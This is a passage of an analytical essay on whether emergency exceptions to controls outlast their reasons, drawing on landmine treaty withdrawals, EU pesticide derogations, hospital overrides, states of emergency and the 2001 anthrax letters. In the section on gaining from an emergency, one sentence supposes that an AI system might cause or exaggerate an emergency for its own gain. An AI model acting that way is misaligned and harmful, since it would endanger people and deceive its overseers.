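The plans now go well beyond "freedom of choice". The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026), citing the *Landmine Monitor*, reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million anti-personnel mines from its own manufacturers. Poland destroyed its last stockpile, of just over a million, in 2016. Finland, which finished destroying its million mines in 2015, plans to start producing another million in 2028. Lithuania expects to spend about €500 million on anti-tank and anti-personnel mines over the coming decades, Brussels Signal reports. Human Rights Watch also lists Latvia among the countries that have indicated they will develop or acquire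 anti-personnel mines. It does not list Estonia, which is consistent with what Pevkur said in 2025.

Exports are a clearer sign of spread. A Lithuanian deputy minister said in July 2025 that the country aimed to sell mines abroad, and Polish officials have raised the prospect of supplying allies. Common Dreams, citing Reuters, names Ukraine as a possible customer. Although Poland is now free to sell mines, Ukraine is still a member of the treaty, which bars it from buying them. The five governments justified leaving the treaty by the need to defend their own borders, so exports would extend the loosening of controls to users and places they did not mention in March 2025. So far these are only intentions, and factories often fall behind schedule.

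The United States never joined the treaty but mostly followed it. Abramson reports that it had used the banned mines only once in recent decades, in Afghanistan in 2002, and had produced no new ones. It had also not given them to others until 2024, when the Biden administration sent mines to Ukraine under what it called a "limited exception" to its policy. Stohl, of the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, thinks this decision may have started the European withdrawals, since it weakened the treaty's standing just before they were announced. The timing is consistent with her view, but the ministers gave Russia as their reason. Liang mentions another American influence, Washington's suggestions that its promise to defend NATO allies might become conditional.

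The United States loosened its landmine policy further soon after making the limited exception. On 2 December 2025 the secretary of defense, Pete Hegseth, rescinded Biden's 2022 policy and directed officials to prepare a new one. His memo removes the geographic restrictions and lets regional commanders decide where to use "non-persistent" mines, which disable themselves after a time but which the treaty still bans. Presidents had already alternately tightened and loosened landmine policy for thirty years, so Hegseth might have rescinded Biden's policy even if no mines had gone to Ukraine. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) quotes the *Landmine Monitor* on visual evidence that American aircraft may have scattered mines in or near populated parts of Iran in March 2026. Those were reportedly anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty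 allows, and the evidence for their use is not conclusive.

### Whether the loosening spread

Lithuania's withdrawal from the Convention on Cluster Munitions took effect on 6 March 2025, twelve days before the joint statement on landmines. The convention bans shells and bombs that scatter many small bomblets, some of which fail to explode and then act much like mines. Leaving it may have made leaving the landmine treaty easier to imagine, at least for Lithuania's government. Garbino and Anctil Avoine call the cluster munitions exit "the next step in the same direction", although it came first, and ask whether chemical or biological weapons will follow.

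The day after Lithuania left the cluster-munitions treaty, Tusk told the Polish parliament that Poland was considering leaving it too, though Poland had never joined. Estonia, Latvia and Finland had not joined either, so Lithuania was the only one of the five countries with a membership to give up. No wave of departures followed elsewhere. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) still lists 124 member countries in September 2026, though that total would not show a single exit offset by a new member.

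In July 2026, Lithuania's parliamentary parties agreed on a plan to lift the country's constitutional ban on nuclear weapons and foreign military bases, according to CNA's *Lithuania moves to end nuclear weapon ban as 'situation getting worse'* (2026). The title of Euronews' *Lithuania moves to lift nuclear weapons ban, following Finland's lead* (2026) indicates that Finland had moved first. The plan advanced in October, and Euronews' *Lithuania takes further step towards lifting nuclear weapons ban* (2026) reports that the Kremlin complained the plan risked raising tensions. Lifting the ban would not entitle Lithuania to build a nuclear weapon, because it is also bound by the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty.

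One small country loosened three bans within two years. Pressure from a single danger, Russia, explains this more simply than erosion spreading from one ban to the next. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to see countries that do not face this danger loosen their bans too. That has not happened with landmines, at least in treaty membership. All five countries that left the treaty are close to Russia, while Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined, Lebanon in the middle of a conflict. Norway also borders Russia and stayed in, but its stretch of border is short and in the Arctic, so it may have less use for mines than Finland does.

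### Why armies held back from gas in the Second World War

Poison gas was nearly absent from the battlefields of the Second World War, the most famous case of a weapons ban that held. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas but not its possession, and many states joined on the condition that they could use gas against an enemy that used it first. The main powers had large stocks when the war began or soon after. Germany murdered prisoners with gas in its camps, but Germany and its main opponents did not use gas on each other's armies in any sustained way.

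Britain had a self-defence justification for using gas in the Second World War. In the summer of 1940, with a German invasion expected, the head of the British army proposed spraying mustard gas on troops as they landed. Churchill supported him, and the air force prepared to do it. No invasion came, so nobody knows whether Britain would have broken the ban. In July 1944, when German flying bombs were falling on London, Churchill asked his military chiefs to study a gas attack on Germany, and they advised against it.

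Fear of retaliation probably explains more of this restraint than anything else. Japan used gas repeatedly in China, which could not reply in kind, as Italy had done in Ethiopia in the 1930s. Japan did not use it in any comparable way against the United States after Roosevelt had threatened to retaliate. The low military value of gas must also have played a part. Soldiers had masks, the wind could carry gas back, and an army trying to advance quickly would not want to contaminate the ground ahead of it.

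Neither of these explains very well why the United States did not use gas on the Pacific islands in 1945. American troops were fighting defenders in caves and tunnels, where gas would have been effective, and Japan had little means of retaliating. Some American officers wanted to use it. Roosevelt's dislike of the weapon and his public promise not to use it first seem to have mattered, though the risk that Japan would use gas against Chinese civilians gave planners another reason to hold back.

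The landmine ban was weaker on each of these counts. Russia already uses mines, so Finland would risk no extra retaliation by laying them. Mines stay where soldiers put them, and the armies concerned think they work. Only the norm against mines was left to hold states back, and it was enough for Norway but not for Finland. Two cases can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that premise 2 is too simple. Demand for a banned weapon seems most likely to overcome the ban when the weapon looks useful and the enemy can't punish its use. States may then withdraw from the ban or breach it, without anyone granting an exception.

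### How much the landmine ban has weakened

The table applies the four measures to anti-personnel mines in the five countries that left the treaty and in Ukraine. It leaves out the United States, which never joined.

| Measure | Before the exits | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use them | No member | Five former members; Ukraine does so in breach |
| For what | Only training in detection and clearance | Any use that humanitarian law allows; some governments also plan exports |
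| For how long | No permitted use at any time | No end date in the five countries; Ukraine says until the war ends |
| Can it be undone? | Finland and Poland had destroyed their stocks | Membership and stored mines, yes; exported mines and mined land, only in part |

The row on duration shows the largest change. An exception can expire, but a withdrawal lasts until a government decides to rejoin and its parliament agrees. Poland could be at peace with Russia for twenty years and still have its mines. The danger is still present, so nobody can yet say that the loosening has outlasted it, and by that test it is not erosion. Exporting the mines would meet the other test for erosion, because it would supply users whom the original reason did not cover. The withdrawals are not justified adaptation either, because the reason parliaments gave, however hastily they debated, was the danger itself.

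How easily a country can reverse its withdrawal from the treaty depends on how far it has gone. Estonia could rejoin without having any mines to destroy. Finland and Poland have each destroyed more than a million mines before and could do so again, at greater expense. Rejoining does not remove mines that an army has already laid, and clearing them can take generations. Local authorities in Finland and Poland still receive requests to clear explosives left from the Second World War, more than eighty years after it ended.

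## How temporary exceptions last and spread

Russia still threatens the countries that left the landmine treaty, so their case cannot yet show whether exceptions outlast or outgrow the danger (premise 3). A better test would use exceptions that have an end date and are common enough to count. European governments have granted thousands of exceptions for pesticides. Hospitals let staff override the limits on access to patient records in an emergency, and their computers log each override. Political scientists have compared what happens to democracies under states of emergency.

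### Banned insecticides on sugar beet

In the EU, the active substance in a pesticide needs EU approval, and each member state then authorises products that contain it. Article 53 of the pesticide regulation lets a member state bypass both controls "in special circumstances". The state may allow a product for up to 120 days, for limited and controlled use, if there is a danger that no other reasonable measure would contain. It makes this decision itself and then informs the other member states.

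Many governments used Article 53 to allow neonicotinoids, insecticides that seed companies coat onto seeds so that the young plant carries the poison in its sap. They are highly toxic to bees. The EU restricted three of them in 2013 and banned their outdoor use in 2018. Sugar-beet growers relied on them against aphids, which spread a group of diseases called virus yellows. *What is an emergency?* (Epstein, Chapron and Verheggen, 2022) cites one study in which treated seed raised sugar yields by an average of 7% where pests were present, and other studies that suggest larger losses without treated seed. Growers can spray other insecticides, but they have to spray several times, and the sprays often miss aphids hiding on the leaves.

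*Beyond the urgency* (Carisio, Simon Delso and Tosi, 2024) gives the fullest count of Article 53 exceptions. Member states granted 3,173 between 2017 and 2021, with 593 to 660 each year. About 12% ran for longer than the legal limit of 120 days, including one in Spain that lasted forty months. The paper also tracks each "granted use", meaning one substance, in one country, on one crop, against one pest. Member states granted 37% of these uses again in a later year, and 3% in every year of the period. Most uses were therefore not renewed within the period, though those first granted in 2021 could not have been. In 2021, 62% of exceptions only extended a product already on the market to a new use, while 21% involved a substance that the EU had not approved.

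Exceptions for neonicotinoids were among the more persistent. Before 2009, the law allowed exceptions only for an "unforeseeable" danger. The current text drops that word, and Belgium described severe outbreaks of virus yellows as "a near certainty" in its applications. Epstein and colleagues argue that a danger expected every year cannot be an emergency. They compare it to hurricanes in Florida, where the state handles the general risk through its building code and orders an evacuation only when a particular storm approaches.

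Regulators and campaigners disagreed about whether the exceptions were necessary. PAN Europe (2017), a group that campaigns against pesticides, found with two partner organisations that 82% of the notifications they obtained gave no economic evidence of the threat and 79% listed no alternative. But the EU's food safety authority judged all 17 of the later sugar beet exceptions it assessed, from 11 countries, to be justified (EFSA, *Neonicotinoids*). An exception can be judged necessary every year and still become permanent in practice. Epstein and colleagues note that 99% of Belgian beet production used neonicotinoids, so there was little evidence of what would happen without them. It becomes harder to find out whether farmers still need such an exception the longer it lasts.

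### The Court of Justice's ruling and what followed

Two campaign groups and a beekeeper challenged six exceptions that Belgium had granted in late 2018. In *Pesticide Action Network Europe ASBL and Others v État belge* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU reasoned that Article 53 is an exception and must be read narrowly. The article lets states depart from the rule that every product needs authorisation, but it does not mention the EU's separate power to ban treated seeds that pose a serious risk. A state therefore may not allow treated seeds that the EU has expressly banned, though it may allow a substance that the EU has merely not approved.

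Epstein and colleagues had defended a similar distinction before the ruling. An emergency procedure makes most sense for a product that regulators would probably approve if they had time, and they have already decided against a banned one. The distinction may still seem the wrong way round, because regulators at least know the risks of a substance they have banned.

The Belgian court had also asked whether a danger that is "foreseeable, common and even cyclical" can count as special circumstances. The judges did not answer because they had already settled the case on the other ground. PAN Europe's *No more derogations for banned pesticides in Romania* claims that the ruling limits exceptions to unforeseen problems and forbids granting them year after year, but the judgment contains neither rule. A government may still be able to grant the same exception every spring for a substance that is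 not expressly banned.

Most governments gave up their neonicotinoid exceptions, some more willingly than others. France's highest administrative court revoked the country's exceptions for 2021 and 2022, according to the Conseil d'État's *Neonicotinoids*. Its Belgian counterpart annulled Belgium's in October 2023, nearly five years after the challenge began and long after farmers had harvested the beet. The Belgian government (2023) stopped granting exceptions for seed treatment with five named substances but continued to allow exceptions for other substances, such as indoxacarb. The European Commission's *Informal Technical Meeting on emergency authorisations* (2023) records that several states warned of severe consequences for beet, maize and sunflower. One of them also cited the effect of Russia's invasion of Ukraine on food supplies, a new reason to keep an exception first granted to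 control insects.

Romania ignored the ruling and kept granting neonicotinoid exceptions, as it had every year since 2013, until its own courts stopped it. Agence Europe's *Bee-killing neonicotinoids* reports that the Commission had already tried in February 2020 to prevent Romania and Lithuania from repeating their exceptions. The Commission did not open an infringement procedure against Romania until October 2025. PAN Europe says that Romania has since proposed taking seed treatment out of the EU pesticide regulation.

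Much depended on the court's authority, which no longer extended to England. Britain had left the EU but kept Article 53 in its own law. Four days after the judgment, the government allowed a neonicotinoid on sugar beet for the third year running, according to The Wildlife Trusts' *UK government allows ‘emergency’ use of banned bee-harming pesticide* (2023). It did so again in 2024, then refused the application for 2025. The control therefore recovered in most of these countries, but in the EU this took a lawsuit lasting years.

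### Emergency access to hospital records

Hospital computer systems usually show employees only the records their jobs require. A doctor treating an unconscious patient cannot wait for permission to see more, so many systems have an override that opens the record at once and logs who used it. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the logs of a hospital that relied heavily on such overrides and found that staff used them too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions.

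The controls have eroded because an exception meant for emergencies has spread into ordinary work. No single override has outlasted its emergency, since each one ends when the employee closes the record. The spread also weakens the audits meant to catch misuse. If staff override the limits all day for good reasons, an auditor will struggle to spot the one employee who read a neighbour's file out of curiosity.

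The study does not show that the overrides increased over time, or that many of them were improper. The original limits may have been too tight. Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), gives some support to this explanation by describing patient care as too unpredictable for strict access rules. It proposes that a clinician's access should follow the patient's treatment. If the rules changed in that way, the looser limits would count as justified adaptation to how hospitals work every day. Staff would also need the override less, and suspicious uses would be easier to notice.

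### States of emergency and democratic decline

A state of emergency lets a government bypass some of the normal limits on its power. Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, used data on sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracies were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The first version of the paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the figure at 59%, so the estimate depends somewhat on the analysis. The increase is also relative. If a democracy normally had a 4% chance of starting to decline in a given year, the chance would be 7% under a state of emergency, and most emergencies would still pass without a decline.

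The link has at least three possible explanations. The emergency powers may themselves cause the decline, because a leader uses them to silence critics and then keeps them. A war or an economic collapse may both prompt the declaration and damage democracy directly. Or a leader who already intends to dismantle democracy may find it convenient to declare an emergency. In the last two cases, democracy might have declined even without the declaration. The first version of the paper cautiously called states of emergency a potential symptom of a sick democracy that "may accelerate" its decay.

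Turkey fits more than one of these explanations. It declared a state of emergency after the failed coup of July 2016 and ended it two years later, but parliament then wrote several emergency powers into ordinary law. That is erosion in the strict sense, though Turkish democracy had been weakening for years before the coup. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to compare countries that declared an emergency with countries that did not, where the crises were similar and the democracies had been equally healthy beforehand. Comparable cases are rare, and governments do not decide at random whether to declare an emergency.

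*Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, finds no robust body of evidence for the common claim that terrorism leads to democratic decline. It tentatively concludes that any such effect probably works through the growth of the state's security apparatus and the corrosion of politics more than through emergency powers. The Israel Democracy Institute describes how India's government relied on presidential orders that amounted to undeclared rule by decree, so a count of formal emergencies will miss some of the most important exceptions.

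### How an exception becomes hard to end

Renewing an exception tends to be easier than getting the first one. In the first year, growers have to persuade a ministry to make an exception to its rule. By the second, the paperwork exists, the crop has come in and nothing has visibly gone wrong. An official who refuses a renewal will be blamed if the harvest fails, whereas nobody can trace a slow loss of wild bees to one official's approval. Formally, the EU requires more at renewal. If the substance is unapproved, applicants must show that they are looking for a permanent alternative. But Carisio and colleagues counted only the exceptions that governments granted, so we cannot tell from their data how often a renewal failed.

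Users build their routines around a temporary exception. Farmers order treated seed, for example, seed companies plan their production to match, and few people invest in other methods. After several years, stopping is harder than it would have been at the start. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) describes something similar with drone swarms in disaster response, where an early choice about which alerts an operator sees can become part of procedures and training, and eventually the normal way to do the job. The argument is conceptual, and Longo does not measure how often this happens.

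The people who benefit then have a reason to defend the exception and the organisation to do so. A seed company, beet growers and sugar manufacturers all joined the Belgian case. But the pesticide makers' association opposes regular use of such exceptions and blames slow approval of alternatives, according to Krishak Jagat's *CropLife Europe’s comment on the ECJ preliminary ruling on art 53* (2023). Lobbying can also fail. In August 2025 France's constitutional court rejected a law to bring back acetamiprid, a neonicotinoid that the EU allows but France bans. The main farm lobbies had supported the law, according to Leali's *France’s top court blocks comeback of controversial insecticide* (2025), but the judges objected that it set no time limit and did not confine the exception to crops under particular threat.

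One exception can also set a precedent for the next. V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding* describes how Hungary's parliament let the prime minister, Viktor Orbán, rule by decree in March 2020 because of COVID-19, with no end date. Parliament repealed that law within months, but further pandemic emergencies followed. In May 2022, days before the last of them expired, the government declared a new one because of the war in Ukraine. Each emergency had its own legal basis and its own danger, but by then ministers, officials and the public were used to government by decree.

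### Higgs's ratchet and its critics

The economic historian Robert Higgs gave the best-known general account of this pattern in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He argued that in a crisis people demand that the government act, and it takes on new powers. When the crisis ends, it gives up only some of them, so it stays larger than it would have been if its earlier growth had continued. Higgs called this a ratchet, after the wheel that turns only one way. He thought this happens partly because officials and the businesses they help want to keep the new arrangements, but he put more weight on a change in ideology, as people who have lived under the new powers come to see them as normal and object less the next time.

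Some American wartime measures have outlasted the wars they were passed for. Roosevelt closed the country's banks in March 1933 under a 1917 law restricting trade with wartime enemies. In 1943 Congress required employers to deduct income tax from wages to help pay for the war, and employers still do.

There are also large counterexamples. The United States ended nearly all its wartime rationing and price controls within two years of the Second World War, and cut its armed forces from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built a larger state, relative to its economy, than the United States did. In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), the legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued that believers in the ratchet have not convincingly explained how it works. They pointed out that if every emergency permanently cut civil liberties,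 Americans should have fewer today than in 1918, but they have more.

Higgs's claim can survive these objections, because it is about whether government grew more than it would have without the crisis. But the claim is hard to test, because nobody can observe how much government would have grown otherwise. The narrower claim in premise 3 is easier to test, because each exception has a stated reason and a date on which it should end.

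### How many exceptions are in force at once

Exceptions can accumulate even without a ratchet. Suppose a government grants five new exceptions a year, and a fifth of those in force end each year. The total rises until as many end as begin, which happens at 25, because a fifth of 25 is five. If half end each year, the total settles at 10. In general, it settles at the number granted each year divided by the share that end each year.

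| Exceptions in force after | If a fifth end each year | If half end each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 | 5 |
| 2 years | 9 | 7.5 |
| 3 years | 12.2 | 8.8 |
| 5 years | 16.8 | 9.7 |
| 10 years | 22.3 | 10.0 |
| The long run | 25 | 10 |

The government in the left-hand column grants exceptions no more freely than the one on the right, but it finishes with two and a half times as many, only because it is slower to end them.

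The pesticide data give a rough idea of which column is more realistic. Once this government's number of exceptions had settled, 42% of those seen over five years in the half-ending version would be renewed at least once, and 2% would be present in all five years. In the fifth-ending version, the figures would be 71% and 23%. Carisio and colleagues found 37% and 3%, close to the half-ending version. Most pesticide exceptions seem to disappear fairly quickly, and neonicotinoids on sugar beet were unusual.

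The model counts every exception equally, although allowing an insecticide on a country's entire beet crop matters far more than allowing a spray for a few orchards. It gives old and new exceptions the same chance of ending, but routines and lobbying probably protect the old ones. It also omits court rulings that end many exceptions at once, as happened in 2023.

The model also leaves out precedent, which could change the result considerably. Suppose the government grants one extra exception each year for every ten in force, on top of the usual five. If a fifth of exceptions end each year, the number in force then settles at 50 instead of 25, but if half end, it settles at 12.5 instead of 10. If the government grants one extra for every five in force and a fifth end each year, the number keeps growing indefinitely, which is the closest the model comes to Higgs's ratchet.

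### The EU's exception for COVID-19 medicines

In July 2020, the EU made a quite different exception for clinical trials of medicines against COVID-19. Some COVID-19 vaccines, including the one developed by Oxford University and AstraZeneca, use a genetically modified virus to carry their instructions into human cells. EU rules on genetically modified organisms normally required an environmental risk assessment and consent before each trial, and countries applied these rules differently. Regulation 2020/1043 suspended the requirement for these trials. Developers still had to limit foreseeable environmental harm, and they still needed an environmental assessment before selling the product through the normal route.

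The exception was narrow from the start. It applied only while the World Health Organization (WHO) had declared COVID-19 a pandemic or the Commission recognised a public health emergency because of it. Once neither condition held, the Commission had to publish a notice to that effect. The WHO ended its global health emergency in May 2023, but it had no formal procedure for declaring a pandemic over. The exception therefore may not have lapsed then, and it would be unsafe to count it as one that ended on schedule.

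The exception does not seem to have spread to other diseases. Companies developing gene therapies, which also often use modified viruses, wanted similar relief, but the 2020 regulation gave them none. In April 2023 the Commission proposed a permanent change for all such trials as part of a wider reform of medicines law. Developers would still have to submit an environmental risk assessment, but a single EU-level review would replace the separate national ones. The change was meant to reduce delays caused by differing national procedures, which companies had complained about before the pandemic. The proposal went through the ordinary legislative process and did not rely on COVID-19, so it is better described as justified adaptation than as erosion, even though the emergency may have made it easier to propose.

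## Biological defence research and the anthrax letters of 2001

Scientists who keep anthrax for defensive research do not need a special exception, as beet growers do to use a banned insecticide, because the treaty that bans biological weapons has always allowed their work. Biological defence therefore has no end date, and its researchers handle the same organisms that an attacker would want. In 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists. The US government eventually concluded that the sender was one of its own vaccine researchers, and suggested that he had wanted to rescue his programme.

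### What the Biological Weapons Convention allows

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bars its members from developing, making or keeping organisms or toxins of types or in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The same stock of anthrax can therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on its intended use.

According to Goldblat (1997), in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, the negotiators understood "prophylactic" to cover diagnosis, treatment and immunisation, and "protective" to cover masks, filters, detectors and decontamination equipment. "Protective" does not let a state hold the agents themselves for defence, retaliation or deterrence. The negotiators left "other peaceful purposes" unclear. The convention thus permits defending people against disease but does not permit a state to justify the weapon as self-defence.

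Outsiders can see what a laboratory stores more easily than they can tell why. Vaccine developers and weapons developers both have to grow the organism and find out how it causes disease. Both also have reasons for secrecy, since a defender's results may show an enemy which protections are weak. Goldblat notes that defensive and offensive preparations may be indistinguishable at certain stages. The convention does not restrict research, set standard quantities, or oblige members to declare what they hold, and it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union falsely told other members that it had no biological weapons.

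### The American projects disclosed in 2001

*U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 4 September 2001) revealed that the United States had for several years run secret research that mimicked the main steps towards a biological arsenal. The projects began under President Clinton. *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger) lists a plant for producing agents, a model of a biological bomb and a plan to make a new strain of anthrax. Officials said they wanted to understand what a hostile state or terrorist group could do.

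The Bush administration defended all of this research, which the White House called purely defensive (RFE/RL, 2001). International Information Programs' *U.S Meeting Biological treaty Obligations, Defense Says* (2001) reports that the Pentagon's spokeswoman, Victoria Clarke, said the United States had complied with the convention in every instance. She described the anthrax project as a feasibility study, meant to find out how much danger a modified strain would pose to troops and civilians. A defender has good reason to want to know this, because a vaccine that works against ordinary anthrax might fail against a modified strain.

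The model bomb is harder to defend because the protective-purposes clause applies only to organisms and toxins. A separate paragraph bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use them "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", and it does not mention protection. Whether a model counts as such a weapon still depends on what its makers intended when they designed it. Goldblat recalls that Switzerland, on ratifying, claimed the right to decide which equipment the ban covers. The United States objected that no state should decide this alone. Yet in 2001 it decided for itself whether its model bomb was allowed, and it would hardly have accepted Iraq's own judgement about a similar model.

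Weeks before the disclosure, the United States had rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the convention. Administration officials said that a significant reason was the need to keep such projects secret. If so, defensive research helped block a stronger control, which probably matters more than whether one model broke the rules. *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* goes further, arguing that such projects make biological attacks more likely by undermining the norm against deliberately causing disease. The evidence for that is thinner. Brugger found little reaction abroad, though the attacks of 11 September came a week later and diverted governments' attention. Bain and Cirincione (2006), in *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism*, wrote that there were fewer state weapons programmes than fifteen years earlier.

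### The anthrax letters

The letters were postmarked 18 September and 9 October 2001. At least 22 people caught anthrax and five died, two of them postal workers in Washington. Suspicion fell first on foreign terrorists because the sender had dated the letters 11 September and ended them with praise of Allah. But the sender also told the senators that the letters contained anthrax and advised the journalists to take penicillin, warnings that would be odd from someone trying to kill as many people as possible.

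Investigators worked on the case for seven years. One early suspect was the scientist Steven Hatfill, but they later traced the spores to a flask he had never had access to. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) names Bruce Ivins as the sole perpetrator. Ivins had created the flask and researched anthrax vaccines at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland. Prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment when he took his own life in July 2008, so no court tested the evidence.

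The Department inferred Ivins's alleged motive largely from his emails and remarks to colleagues. By its account, the anthrax vaccine he was helping a company produce kept failing potency tests in 2001. Critics blamed the vaccine for illness among Gulf War veterans, and his managers were considering moving him to work on a different disease. Within months of the letters, the Food and Drug Administration had fast-tracked and approved the vaccine, although it did not meet the original potency standard. The Department says that "his program was suddenly rejuvenated". It also describes serious mental illness and long-standing personal obsessions, so it does not present the crime as a purely calculated career decision.

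If the account of the vaccine's approval is right, the regulator granted in an emergency an approval it had been withholding. That supports premise 2, that demand produces exceptions, no matter who sent the letters.

The FBI had asked for an independent review of its science. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found the genetic evidence consistent with Ivins's flask, but called the link "not as conclusive as stated" by the Department. Some of the matching mutations might have arisen independently, and the data did not rule out other sources. The review also found no scientific basis for estimating how much skill the sender needed, or whether the work took days or months. This weakens the Department's arguments that very few people were capable of the work and that Ivins's unexplained late nights in the laboratory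 fitted the time required.

The committee took no view on anyone's guilt. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) says the committee did not review classified material and had no remit to judge the police work. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. closes case on anthrax letters* quotes Ivins's lawyer, who said there was no evidence that his client had done anything, and Congressman Rush Holt, who doubted that the FBI's case would stand up in court.

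The committee agreed that the spores belonged to the Ames strain, which the army institute had received from Texas in 1981 and which laboratories around the world later shared for research. The attacker's material therefore probably came, directly or indirectly, from work meant to protect people. Late in its study, however, the committee learned of inconsistent traces of the strain at an overseas site linked to a terrorist group, and it asked for a more thorough review of them.

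### More money and more laboratories

According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, many people took the letters as proof that the worst bioterrorism scenarios were realistic. The center thinks this was the wrong lesson, because the anthrax appears to have come from an American defence laboratory far more capable than any terrorist group.

Biodefence funding nevertheless rose quickly. Tucker, in *Biological Threat Assessment*, reports that federal spending on civilian biodefence was $414 million at the time of the attacks. The Bush administration requested about $7.6 billion for 2005, more than eighteen times as much. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) attracted thousands of academic scientists to work on the most feared pathogens. In 2008, budget analysts still thought biodefence spending might settle at about $7.5 billion a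 year.

Much of this work needs high-containment laboratories, which are those at the top two levels of a four-level safety scale. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned in 2007 that no agency knew how many of these laboratories the country had or was responsible for tracking the number. It later counted the level-3 laboratories registered to handle listed pathogens, and found that they had increased from about 400 in 2004 to more than 1,300 in 2008. It called for a national strategy, and in 2013 it said that nobody had still worked out how many laboratories the country needed.

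Congress meanwhile passed laws in 2001 and 2002 that barred certain people from handling listed pathogens, required laboratories to register what they held, and introduced security checks on staff. Fear of another attack therefore led to tighter controls on individuals, but also to many more people having lawful access.

These two changes have opposite effects on the risk of misuse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each person with access has a 1 in 100,000 chance of misusing that access each year. The chance that at least one person does so is 0.4% a year among 400 people and 9.5% among 10,000. To cancel that increase, the security checks would have to make the average person 25 times less likely to misuse access. For comparison, the Department of Justice counted up to 377 people who had access to the containment suites in two buildings of the army institute between 1997 and the 2001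 letters.

The expansion may still have been justified, because natural outbreaks also create a lasting need for such laboratories. But loosening controls counts as justified adaptation only if the people responsible have openly examined that reason, and the auditors complained that nobody had done so.

### Gaining from an emergency

Anyone who gains from an emergency has a reason to exaggerate one and, very occasionally, to cause one. In June 2002 Leonard Gregg, a part-time firefighter in Arizona, lit a fire because he wanted paid work putting it out. The fire became part of the largest wildfire recorded in the state up to that time, and he pleaded guilty. The government accused Ivins of something similar, but he did not confess and no court reached a verdict.

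Causing an emergency is much rarer than exaggerating one because it is far riskier. Let *G* be what a person gains if nobody finds out, *L* what he loses if somebody does, and *q* the chance of discovery. A person who weighs the odds goes ahead only if (1 − *q*)*G* is greater than *qL*. If *L* is a hundred times *G*, as it might be if he would go to prison, a 1% chance of discovery is enough to stop him. Someone who overstates a threat in a budget request risks almost nothing, because nobody can prove that the attack was never likely. He may also sincerely believe in the threat, since people who spend their careers on a danger tend to think it important, and they are sometimes right.

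The value of *q* depends partly on whether investigators can trace an attack. An article by the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, says that tracing has improved since 2001 but is still not fully ready for the next attack. The calculations also assume a calm and selfish person, and the Department of Justice does not describe Ivins that way.

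Gaining from an emergency is poor evidence of having caused it. Thousands of scientists benefited from the money that followed the letters, and almost all of them plainly had nothing to do with the crime. A gain can be a motive only if the person foresaw it, and the Department concedes that Ivins could hardly have expected the award he later received for his anthrax work. Anyone who attributes the same motive to an AI system also has to show that the system foresaw the gain.

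Even in hindsight, it is hard to establish whether a threat was exaggerated. Bain and Cirincione thought in 2006 that officials and commentators had greatly exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism. The United States has seen no attack comparable to the anthrax letters since 2001, which is consistent with their view but also with a real threat that the defences deterred.

### Pauses and resumptions in risky pathogen research

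Research on dangerous pathogens expanded after 2001 because of fear of attackers, but concern about the research itself has mostly led to tighter rules. The dispute is about *gain-of-function research*, experiments that give a microbe new or stronger properties, such as spreading more easily. Supporters say it shows which natural strains to watch and helps prepare vaccines. Critics worry that a laboratory accident could start the kind of pandemic the work is meant to prevent.

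| Date | What prompted the change | What changed in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Experiments that made bird flu spread between ferrets | Flu researchers paused such work for about a year; the government issued its first policy on dual-use research of concern |
| October 2014 | Accidents in federal laboratories | The government paused funding for certain work on flu, SARS and MERS |
| December 2017 | A three-year review | The government lifted the pause and introduced review of individual projects |
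| May 2024 | COVID-19 and criticism of the earlier rules | A broader policy, due to take effect a year later |
| May 2025 | Suspicion that COVID-19 came from a laboratory | President Trump ordered funding suspended and a stricter policy written |
| July 2026 | The 2025 order | A ban on federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research |

The 2014 pause had an emergency exception that let an agency head continue a project if it was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security. Officials allowed about half of the twenty or so affected projects to go on. Several concerned MERS, which was killing people at the time and had no vaccine. The exception was generous but did not become permanent in that form, because the 2017 rules replaced both the pause and its exception with a review of each project.

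In *Headwinds and harm*, the virologist Wain-Hobson, who campaigns against such experiments, recalls that concern rose sharply when people began to suspect that COVID-19 came from a laboratory leak, yet little changed in the United States until the 2024 policy. The 2025 order was also slow to take effect. Reason (2025) reported that September that the order's deadlines had passed without a new policy, and that there were signs the NIH was still funding risky virology. By contrast, biodefence spending grew eighteenfold within three years of the anthrax letters. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a government can presumably spend money faster than it can agree on a definition, but it suggests that fear leads governments to expand defence programmes more readily than to restrain them.

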